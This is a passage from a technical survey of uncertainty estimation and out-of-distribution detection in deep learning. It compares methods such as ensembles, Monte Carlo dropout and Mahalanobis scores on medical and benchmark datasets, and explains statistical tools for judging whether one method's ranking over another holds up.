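On severe cases, Monte Carlo dropout is clearly the best of the four methods and variational inference is the worst. On the Indian images, variational inference has the lowest AUROC before any referral, but its AUROC improves when half the patients are referred to a doctor, while the other three get worse. With 70% referred, the single network is close to chance on the remaining patients.

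The failure looks milder when measured by accuracy, but it is still serious. Referring 70% of the US images to doctors cut the error of Monte Carlo dropout from 9.1% to 1.9%. Doing the same with the Indian images cut it only from 13.2% to 11.8%, so most of the doctors' extra work would have brought little benefit.

A hospital that checked only the ordinary AUROC would have missed the problem, because every method had a higher AUROC on the Indian images than on the US ones. Nearly all the methods also met the British health service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian images, while only the versions of Monte Carlo dropout met it on the US images. Calibration would not have revealed the problem either. Under the country shift, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than variational inference (0.09 versus 0.13), but variational inference was much better at choosing whom to refer.

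The severity results need some caution because every image in that test shows a sick eye. A program that always answered "sick" would get 100%, so any method that leans towards that answer gets a higher accuracy.

As with the intensive care patients, a method could detect a shift and still handle it badly. When Band and colleagues used entropy to tell severe cases from ordinary ones, Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 34.9%. An ensemble built with another form of variational inference reached 79.7%, but it diagnosed only 54.4% of the severe cases correctly. Monte Carlo dropout was confident about severe disease and usually right, so a benchmark that scored methods on flagging these images would have ranked the much worse diagnostic tool higher.

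Band and colleagues chose the settings for these results using only US images. When they also used a small set of Indian images to choose settings, without training on them, accuracy and referral quality improved considerably. A hospital could get a similar improvement by labelling a few hundred of its own cases before it uses a system.

### Where ensembles won across WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues compared methods on six WILDS datasets, five of which are classification tasks. Besides ECE, they used a signed version that omits the absolute values and so equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. A negative value means overconfidence. Overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others, but in these experiments most models were either overconfident or underconfident at nearly all levels.

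The comparison included SWAG, which saves a network's weights several times late in training and samples new networks from the range they cover. Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles of models trained with SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and the other methods. On the three image classification tasks (camera traps, satellite images and microscope images of cells), ensembles were generally more accurate and less overconfident than single models. They had this advantage even though all members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layer. Using Bayesian members instead of ordinary ones improved the results only a little.

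Ensembles did not have this benefit on the two text tasks, Amazon reviews and CivilComments. The CivilComments classifier flags toxic comments, and its score is its accuracy on the demographic group where it does worst. Here ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Variational inference in the last layer gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, but on Amazon it was significantly more overconfident than an ordinary network.

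Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of the text ensembles stayed too similar because they started from the same pretrained model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the image ensembles also shared a starting point and still improved. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so the result may not apply to other language models.

Averaging also doesn't guarantee good calibration. It usually lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident. The correction needed varied greatly between datasets. An ordinary network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 points on new camera traps and by 31.6 points on the worst group in CivilComments. The second figure is high partly because testers pick that group for its low accuracy.

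These datasets all have many training examples, whereas a new clinical project may have only a few hundred. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied small training sets for predicting numbers instead of classes. On a dataset on building energy use, Monte Carlo dropout did better than ensembles when both were trained on 50 examples, but worse when they were trained on 200.

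### Confident mistakes on skin lesions

*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compares five uncertainty methods, all using the same type of network, at separating malignant skin lesions from others. Its 92,092 images come from 18 sources with real differences in cameras, patients and procedures. However, every source was also represented in the training data, so the study does not test transfer to a new hospital.

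A deep ensemble was uncertain about most of the images it misclassified. Referring the 20% of cases it was least certain about lowered the error rate from 7.4% on all cases to 2.5% on the rest. On a test set of 5,920 images, that means about 440 mistakes before referral and about 120 after, so the referred cases contained nearly three quarters of the mistakes. The methods also largely agreed on which images were hard, with rank correlations between their entropies ranging from 0.54 to 0.91.

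To study the remaining mistakes, Koole and colleagues counted, for each method, how many of the other four misclassified the same image. Average entropy rose with this count up to three, as it should, but fell when all four were wrong, and overconfidence was highest on those images. These lesions look like clear examples of the wrong class. A system that refers only uncertain cases would not refer them, and adding a second method would help little because it would tend to make the same confident mistake.

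One possible cause is that the networks may have learned to associate measurement markers with harmless lesions, although clinicians are more likely to measure lesions that look suspicious. Nearly all the non-malignant images with very low entropy contained a marker that a clinician had placed beside the lesion. Koole and colleagues report this observation but did not measure the markers' effect.

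Of all the sources, images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital in Sydney had the highest average entropy and the lowest accuracy for every method. The deep ensemble still classified 72% of these images correctly, compared with 63% for the next-best method. The Sydney images have a white background, while those from the other sources have a black one. When Koole and colleagues painted the background black on 16 of the Sydney images, entropy fell for all five methods, so part of the uncertainty came from the background.

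The study provides little evidence about people with darker skin. The test set had practically no malignant lesions from people with the darkest of six skin types, and only three to six from each of the next two darkest. Entropy was lower for darker skin, but this reflects the shortage of malignant cases and isn't evidence that the model works well.

### Do artificial corruptions predict behaviour on real shifts?

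Benchmark results predict some broad patterns under real changes, but not which method will have the most reliable confidence. Seligmann and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested the same methods on CIFAR-10-C and WILDS. The middle columns of the table show accuracy minus average confidence in percentage points, so a negative number means overconfidence.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 | Strongest corruption | WILDS image classification |
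|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −4.5 | −21.7 | Usually overconfident |
| Deep ensemble | +0.3 | −7.5 | Less overconfident than a single network |
| SWAG | +4.2 | −1.2 | Less well calibrated than variational inference on two of three tasks |
| Variational inference | −4.6 | −26.8 | Better calibrated than SWAG on two of three tasks |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | +9.9 | +8.2 | More overconfident than a deep ensemble |

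The first two rows support the use of artificial tests. Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly predict that an ensemble will be less overconfident than a single network on photographs from new cameras. The last three rows are evidence against relying on artificial tests. On the corrupted images, SWAG is almost perfectly calibrated and variational inference is the most overconfident method in the table, but their order reverses on camera traps and satellite images. The ensemble of SWAG models is underconfident on corrupted images but more overconfident than a deep ensemble on the real shifts.

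Some of the reversal may come from differences in the networks rather than the type of shift. The CIFAR-10 networks were small and trained from scratch, while the WILDS networks were larger and pretrained, and used variational inference only in their last layer. Either way, someone choosing a method can't assume the CIFAR-10 results will hold in a hospital, which is also unlikely to use a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

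Koh and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether gains in robustness carry over to other settings. In one study, adding blur to the training images improved accuracy on naturally blurry photographs. Other studies found networks that were robust to corruptions but not to a change of dataset. They also found a training method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

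These findings are consistent if an artificial change helps mainly when it imitates the real one. Koh and colleagues report that varying stain colours during training can close the accuracy gap on slides like those in Camelyon17, where staining is the main difference between hospitals, but this requires knowing in advance what will change. The retinopathy results are a harder case because AUROC rose in the new country while referral by uncertainty stopped working. Corruption tests usually measure whether accuracy falls, so they would not prepare a tester for this.

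Results on one real shift don't reliably predict results on another either. On Camelyon17, the same models had an average accuracy of 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, although the first figure was raised by stopping training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest. Ten training runs with identical settings gave similar results at the fourth hospital but widely different ones at the fifth.

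## Does the ranking of methods survive a change of dataset?

Rankings of methods for new-class detection often change, sometimes greatly, when the unknown images come from a different dataset. Rankings on other tasks are sometimes more stable. For example, deep ensembles led almost every test in one large comparison of images, text and advertising data. But many published gaps between methods are small enough that the order can depend on which training runs, patients or datasets the tester used.

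### Six unknown sets, six winners

Denipitiyage and colleagues list the AUROC of 35 methods for CIFAR-100 classifiers on each of the six unknown sets in OpenOOD v1.5. The table shows three of these methods and the best method on each set. The Mahalanobis column is for the version that combines several layers of the network.

| Unknown set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis, several layers | Best of 35 methods |
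|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 78.2% | 43.9% | 79.4% (GEN) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82.1% | 81.6% | 48.8% | 99.9% (outlier exposure) |
| MNIST | 76.1% | 83.8% | 98.2% | 98.2% (Mahalanobis, several layers) |
| SVHN | 78.4% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 97.2% (CIDER) |
| Textures | 77.3% | 79.3% | 69.8% | 89.6% (Generalized ODIN) |
| Places365 | 79.2% | 79.5% | 42.3% | 83.4% (relative Mahalanobis) |

ODIN beats MSP by 7.7 points when the unknown images are handwritten digits from MNIST, but trails it by 3.9 points when they are photographed digits from SVHN. Both datasets are far-OOD and both show digits, so neither the "far" label nor the subject of the images predicts which method does better. The Mahalanobis version is almost perfect on MNIST but worse than chance on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Places365, so testing it only on MNIST could make it look like the best detector available.

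A different method scores best on each of the six sets. The winners include three methods that change the training. Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of unknown images, CIDER trains it to group the features of each class tightly, and Generalized ODIN also changes the training. GEN, another winner, calculates a score from all the softmax probabilities, and the relative Mahalanobis score corrects each distance for how unusual the input is compared with the training set as a whole. Several of the winners do badly on other sets, such as CIDER, which scores 67.6% on CIFAR-10, almost 11 points below MSP.

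Averages can hide these reversals. Outlier exposure has a near-OOD average of 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for MSP, but it scores 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet and only 76.7% on CIFAR-10, where it is worse than MSP. Its whole advantage comes from Tiny ImageNet, the test set that most resembles the outlier images it trained on.

Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the ODIN reversal. Each figure is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.9 points on MNIST and 0.8 to 0.9 points on SVHN. If the runs are independent, the standard error is roughly 1.3 points for the MNIST gap and 0.7 points for the SVHN gap, and each gap is more than five times its standard error.

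Some methods consistently beat MSP. GEN beats it on all six sets by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and temperature scaling does so by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Denipitiyage and colleagues' method, which trains the network to rank all the classes in a consistent order, beats MSP on all six sets by 0.4 to 9.3 points. It is therefore safer to claim that one of these methods improves on MSP for CIFAR-100 than to claim that any method is the best.

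### Why confidence and distance can disagree

Two artificial datasets show how such reversals can arise. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) placed two known classes and a group of unknown points on a plane. They compared the MSP of a linear classifier with a score based on each point's distance to the closest training point. Both approaches classified all the known test points correctly.

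| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known class A | Cluster around (−10, −10) | Ring around (−5, −5), plus six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8) |
| Known class B | Cluster around (−2, −2) | Ring around (8, 8) |
| Unknown points | Cluster around (6.5, 6.5) | Cluster around (0, 0) |
| AUROC of MSP | 0% | 100% |
| AUROC of the distance score | 100% | 32.5% |

In dataset 1, a line halfway between the known clusters satisfies $x_1 + x_2 = -12$. The difference between the two logits grows in proportion to

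$$|x_1 + x_2 + 12|$$

This value is 8 at the centre of either known cluster and 25 at the centre of the unknown one. If the constant of proportionality is 0.5, the classifier assigns 98.2% confidence to a typical known point and 99.9996% to a typical unknown point. MSP therefore ranks every unknown point as more familiar than every known one. The distance score easily separates the unknown points from the known ones, because the unknown cluster is about 12 units from the nearest known cluster.

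In dataset 2, the unknown points are between the two classes and close to the boundary, so the classifier is less confident about them than about any known point. The distance score fails because the known points are spread out. Both rings have a radius of 2.5, with neighbouring points about 1.7 units apart on the first ring (nine points) and about 1.0 apart on the second (15 points). Only half of the known points are in the training set, so a test point's neighbours are often missing from it and the closest training point is further away. The centre of the unknown cluster, however, is only 1.1 units from the centre of the six outliers.

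A different distance score can succeed in this example where confidence does. Tajwar and colleagues also tried averaging the squared distances to all the training points in each class and taking the smallest average. This reduces the influence of the six outliers and raises the AUROC on dataset 2 from 32.5% to 100%. The same score would also work on dataset 1, where the unknown cluster is far from both classes. Averaging over both classes instead of taking the closest one gives 0% on dataset 2, because the unknown points lie between the classes and so have a smaller average distance than the known points.

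No version was best on every set of real images either. With a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, averaging within each class gave the best AUROC of the three on SVHN (76.2%), while averaging over everything gave 44.1%. On LSUN's pictures of scenes, averaging over everything did better (82.7%) than averaging within each class (77.4%).

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

For their main experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on seven unknown sets, including photographs of celebrities' faces. They left out pairs of known and unknown sets that shared many classes, which left 16 pairs. Every method used a 34-layer ResNet, and none was tuned on unknown images. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 16, on which the first method had the higher AUROC.

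| Comparison | Full training set | 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better than another, because none beats another on all 16 dataset pairs. That is a strict standard, since with the full training set the Mahalanobis score beats MSP on 14 of them. It loses only when CIFAR-100 is the known set and the unknown images show similar everyday objects, from either CIFAR-10 or STL-10, which has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the exceptions are near-OOD pairs, which often matter most.

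The size of the training set changes the ranking of methods more than the choice of unknown images does. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis score's decline on smaller training sets to the estimation of its matrix $\Sigma$. The network's last layer has 512 features, so $\Sigma$ has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. The classifiers also become much less accurate with less data, falling from 79.3% to 37.4% on CIFAR-100, so the matrix may not be the only cause.

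Counting wins and averaging scores can produce opposite rankings. When the training set is a tenth of CIFAR-10, ODIN beats the Mahalanobis score on three of the five unknown sets. But its average AUROC is lower, at 74.4% compared with 78.2%, because it scores only 55.5% on SVHN, where Mahalanobis reaches 89.7%. A tester who mainly wants to avoid total failure on any one set would therefore choose Mahalanobis.

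The ranking of methods can differ between papers even when the pair of datasets is the same. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and SVHN as the unknown one, ODIN beats MSP by 0.5 points in the experiment by Tajwar and colleagues but loses by 3.9 points in the table by Denipitiyage and colleagues. The two comparisons differ in the networks used and in how ODIN's settings were chosen.

Choosing settings with unknown images can also reverse the ranking. Without those images, Mahalanobis leads ODIN on this pair by 88.1% to 81.2%. When Tajwar and colleagues let both methods choose their settings using SVHN images, ODIN led by 96.2% to 94.3%. The best settings could also depend on the amount of training data. On this pair, the size of input change that suited ODIN with the full training set gave very poor results with a tenth of it, and vice versa.

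Tajwar and colleagues argue that new-class detection, as researchers usually define it, is too broad to have one best method, because the unknown images can be anything. They recommend studying narrower problems in which methods might behave consistently, such as detection with little training data or with a few examples of the unknown images.

### The known classes matter too

Changing the known classes can alter the ranking as much as changing the unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues found that no method ranks first on all four of their standard benchmarks and that the ranking can be quite different between benchmarks. The table gives AUROC for five scores that work on an already trained classifier. The classifier is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three benchmarks.

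| Score | Group | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Near | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Temperature scaling | Near | 88.1% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
| ReAct | Near | 87.1% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 77.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | Near | 90.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| ASH | Near | 75.3% | 78.2% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| MSP | Far | 90.7% | 77.8% | 90.1% | 85.2% |
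| Temperature scaling | Far | 91.0% | 78.7% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| ReAct | Far | 90.4% | 80.4% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | Far | 93.0% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| ASH | Far | 78.5% | 80.6% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

ASH's performance changes the most between datasets. It ranks 15th of the 20 scores of this kind on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, 12 points behind MSP, but first on those for ImageNet-200. Both benchmarks use a ResNet-18, so network architecture cannot explain the change, though ImageNet-200 has larger images and different unknown sets. On the near-OOD sets, nearest neighbour is the best of the 20 on CIFAR-10 but scores five points below MSP on ImageNet-1K.

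Narrower claims are more consistent across datasets. Nearest neighbour beats MSP on the far-OOD sets of all four benchmarks, and temperature scaling beats MSP in all eight comparisons, although its smallest lead is only 0.06 points. A practitioner could expect nearest neighbour to help with images very different from the training data, but should test it before relying on it for similar ones. Even this expectation depends on the networks and unknown sets in the suite. On ImageNet-OOD, nearest neighbour trailed MSP by about 20 points, and the newer scores lost almost all of their lead.

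Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent testing in the original papers. Researchers who develop a method on ImageNet alone may not notice that it fails on small images. This explains how a method came to depend on one kind of dataset, but not why the ranking changes in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, which used the same tests for every method. The methods themselves must respond differently to the datasets.

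### Where ensembles kept their lead

The evidence for a stable ranking is stronger when researchers compare prediction methods, such as ensembles and variational inference, on shifted inputs that still have correct labels. Ovadia and colleagues did this with images, text and tabular data on ad clicks.

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" tested methods on MNIST digits that were rotated or moved by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were heavily rotated or moved. It was less confident overall, and its confident predictions were more often right. Someone choosing a method from this experiment would have chosen variational inference.

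The ranking of methods was different on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the images much as ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C do. All methods had similar calibration errors under mild corruption, but ensembles had the lowest under severe corruption. An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so they also trained single networks and dropout networks with twice as many filters. Under medium or severe corruption, these were no more accurate or better calibrated than the smaller versions, which suggests that size alone does not explain the ensembles' lead.

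For text, a small network was trained on ten of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, then tested on posts about the other ten and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Ensembles had clearly the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, and were the only method whose uncertainty was consistently higher on the unseen topics than on the known ones. Two methods that save computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer did worse than an ordinary network.

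The advertising table, Criteo, has 37 million rows with 13 numerical and 26 categorical columns. Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones, which roughly imitates a website where old advertisers and products disappear and new ones arrive. Ensembles had the best AUROC for predicting clicks and the best Brier score at most levels of this shift. Monte Carlo dropout overtook them on the Brier score when more than 60% of the categories were random. Variational inference performed so poorly throughout that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of the main plot.

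Apart from MNIST, the order was mostly consistent across these datasets, and a further test on genetic sequences agreed with it. This is good evidence that ensembles are a sensible default and that MNIST results are a poor basis for choosing a method. It is weaker evidence against variational inference in general, because the researchers applied it differently on different datasets. On MNIST they applied it to every layer, but on CIFAR-10 they applied it to one layer in each block of a network they had also redesigned in other ways. They found it hard to get the method to work at all on ImageNet and with their text network. Its fall in the ranking may therefore be partly because it is difficult to train.

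Temperature scaling can also help on one dataset and harm on another, because the constant that corrects confidence on familiar data can be wrong for unfamiliar data. Its predictions were well calibrated on ordinary and mildly damaged test images, but its calibration error rose considerably as the damage increased. On the shifted Criteo data, its Brier score was worse than the uncorrected network's.

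Ensembles also do not lead on every dataset. The shifts in these experiments are artificial, and later work found that ensembles did not improve calibration on the two WILDS text tasks and did poorly at selecting which Indian eye patients to refer to a doctor.

### A different task also changes the order

The best method can change with the task, even when the images stay the same. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 methods on ImageNet, using the same type of network and five training runs for each. The Mahalanobis method was the best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, but among the worst at identifying wrong predictions on clean photographs. Its scores also did not correlate with how much human labellers disagreed.

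Its success on corrupted photographs was also narrow. Mucsányi and colleagues had trained the method to recognise corruptions at the second of five severity levels, the same level used in the test. At the third level its advantage disappeared. DDU, which also measures how typical an image's features are, came last on the original test with an AUROC of 67.5%, so two methods built on a similar idea can rank at opposite ends.

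Different methods did best on calibration. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible weights around those of a trained network, had much lower calibration errors than an ordinary network but were no better at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Both methods also used extra validation data to adjust their probabilities, and the Mahalanobis method used extra validation data for its own task.

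The choice of dataset mattered as well. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10, this time with 19 methods, and compared the rankings on 13 tasks. On nine of the tasks, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less. Rank correlation has a simple formula when there are no ties. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and there are $n$ methods, then

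$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one dataset and 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 on another. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The best method has dropped to third place, and the two weakest have swapped.

A low rank correlation matters little when methods are nearly tied, because tiny changes can reorder them and choosing a lower-ranked one makes little difference. On ImageNet, nearly all methods were within 1.4 points of an ordinary network at separating right from wrong predictions, and most were within a three-point range on abstention. The large differences on corrupted photographs matter more.

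CIFAR-10 was also misleading about how the methods behave under corruption. The methods' ability to separate right from wrong predictions declined with accuracy on CIFAR-10, but stayed almost constant on ImageNet even as accuracy fell below 25%. A tester who used only CIFAR-10 would have concluded that uncertainty estimates become unreliable just when they are needed, whereas the ImageNet results suggest that they can stay reliable even when the classifier is usually wrong.

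Some methods produce many predictions per image, which a formula must turn into one number. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 formulas and reported the best one for each method and task, so that a badly chosen formula wouldn't hide a good method. A user would have to pick the formula in advance, so some of these methods look better in the study than they would in use. Methods that directly output a single number had no formula to choose.

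### How large must a gap be?

When one method scores slightly better than another after both have trained on the same data, different training data might have reversed the order. Zhan and colleagues measured this for six methods on five tabular regression datasets, one artificial and four real, where the task is to predict a number such as the strength of concrete or the resistance of a yacht hull.

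For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random training sets at each of five sizes, from 30 to 500 rows, and tested every model on the same held-out rows. Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a counterpart of the Brier score for numbers. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the answer is at most $z$, and the true answer is $y$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

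where $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

A statistical model uses the 50 results to estimate the probability that one method has a better average than another. On the artificial data, the probability that Monte Carlo dropout beats a deep ensemble was 1.4% with 30 training rows and about 100% with 50. On the concrete data, it was 45% with 200 rows and still below 95% with 500. No number of rows made the rankings reliable on every dataset.

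Even near-certainty about the average does not mean that one new experiment would show the same order. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference (MDD), the smallest true gap that a new comparison would get in the right direction at least 80% of the time:

$$\text{MDD} = 0.84\,\sqrt{V + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ describe how much each method's score varies between training sets, and $V$ is the remaining uncertainty about the average gap. The factor 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution.

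The next table applies the formula to their published averages and standard deviations for the artificial data. The MDD values are approximate because this calculation treats the two methods' results as independent, although both methods were trained on the same 50 random sets.

| Training rows | Dropout, average CRPS | Ensemble, average CRPS | Gap | Approximate MDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
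| 50 | 0.192 | 0.206 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

With 50 rows, dropout is almost certainly better on average, but the gap is smaller than the MDD. By the same approximation, a researcher who trained each method once would find the ensemble ahead about 27% of the time. With 200 rows, the gap is well above the MDD, and a single comparison would usually be enough to identify the better method. The MDD is a lenient standard, since it only requires a comparison to favor the right method four times out of five, not to reach statistical significance.

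The formula also works for classification scores that vary in roughly the same way. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, Denipitiyage and colleagues report 80.67% for their method and 80.27% for MSP, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.11 points over three runs. The approximate MDD is 0.40 points, the same as the gap, so one new run of each method would show the same order about 80% of the time.

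Three runs are also too few to measure the variation itself. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to more than six times the measured value. When a paper reports "± 0.1" from three runs, the true standard deviation could easily be several tenths of a point.

When many methods are compared, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky. Suppose 35 methods are equally good and each measured AUROC has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 35 results will, on average, be about one point above the true value. New training runs for the apparent winner would remove this advantage.

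### Why overlapping folds exaggerate the evidence

With small datasets, researchers often compare two methods by cross-validation and apply a t-test to the differences between their scores on each fold. If there are $J$ differences with an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the ordinary test calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{1/J}}$$

This assumes that the $J$ differences are independent, but the models that produced them were trained on mostly the same data. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their rows. A single unusual row in the shared part can therefore favour method A in many folds.

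Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two of the differences and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The variance of their average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{J} + \rho\right)$$

The measured $s^2$ is too small, because it averages $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ and leaves out the variation that all folds share. Expressed through $s^2$, the variance of the average is therefore about

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

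The corrected resampled t-test assumes that $\rho$ equals the share of rows in the test part. If $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of test and training rows, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ becomes $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the test is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{1/J + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}}$$

Suppose a researcher repeats ten-fold cross-validation ten times, which gives 100 differences, and method A leads by one point on average with a standard deviation of three points. The ordinary test gives $t = 3.3$ and a p-value of about 0.001. The corrected test replaces 1/100 with 1/100 + 1/9 in the variance, which lowers $t$ to 0.96 and raises the p-value to about 0.34, so the results are compatible with no difference between the methods.

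Repeating the cross-validation more times makes the problem worse for the ordinary test, because its standard error shrinks towards zero as $J$ grows, even though the researcher has collected no new data. The corrected standard error never falls below $s\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}$, which is $s/3$ for ten folds. The correction is only a rule of thumb, because the true correlation depends on the methods and the data, and the researcher cannot determine it from the fold results.

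### Comparing methods on repeated patients

The corrected test deals with overlapping training sets, but not with several records from the same patient. If each patient has $m$ records and the results for two records of one patient have a correlation of $r$, the variance of an average over all records is larger than for independent records by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With 50 patients, 20 records each and a correlation of 0.5 between records from the same patient, the variance of an average is 10.5 times what it would be if the records were independent. The 1,000 records carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, and an ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 3.2.

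A bootstrap over patients avoids having to estimate the correlation:

1. Draw 50 patients at random from the 50 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the records of each drawn patient, and include them twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC of both methods on these records and subtract one from the other.
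4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

Using the same patients for both methods in step 3 matters because a difficult patient usually lowers both scores. Suppose the two AUROCs are 84% and 80%, with standard errors of three points and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. Their separate 95% intervals, 78.1% to 89.9% and 74.1% to 85.9%, overlap widely, but the interval for the difference runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points, which excludes zero. Overlapping intervals, like those in the leukaemia study, therefore do not show that two methods are equally good.

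This bootstrap holds the trained models fixed. It estimates how much the comparison would change with other patients from the same source, but not with another training run or another hospital. It also becomes unreliable with few patients, as the false alarms in Alve's simulations showed.

### Datasets as the unit of evidence

To claim that a method is better in general, a researcher has to count each dataset as one observation, as a clinical trial counts each patient. More images from one unknown set make the result on that set more precise, but they do not show how the method would perform on another. The 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k already keep the sampling error below four points, whereas the best FPR@95 for the same network ranges from 1.2% to 65.0% across unknown sets.

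Counting dataset pairs as independent tests can overstate the evidence for a ranking. In the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs. If each pair were an independent coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur only 0.4% of the time. But the pairs use only three known datasets. Six of them share SVHN as the known set, and Mahalanobis wins all six by between 0.5 and 1.2 points, so these are closer to one result than to six.

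Mahalanobis wins on most of the unknown sets for each of the three known datasets. If each known dataset counts as one trial, that is three wins out of three, and three coin tosses all land on the same side 25% of the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence about these networks and datasets, but very little evidence about a fourth known dataset.
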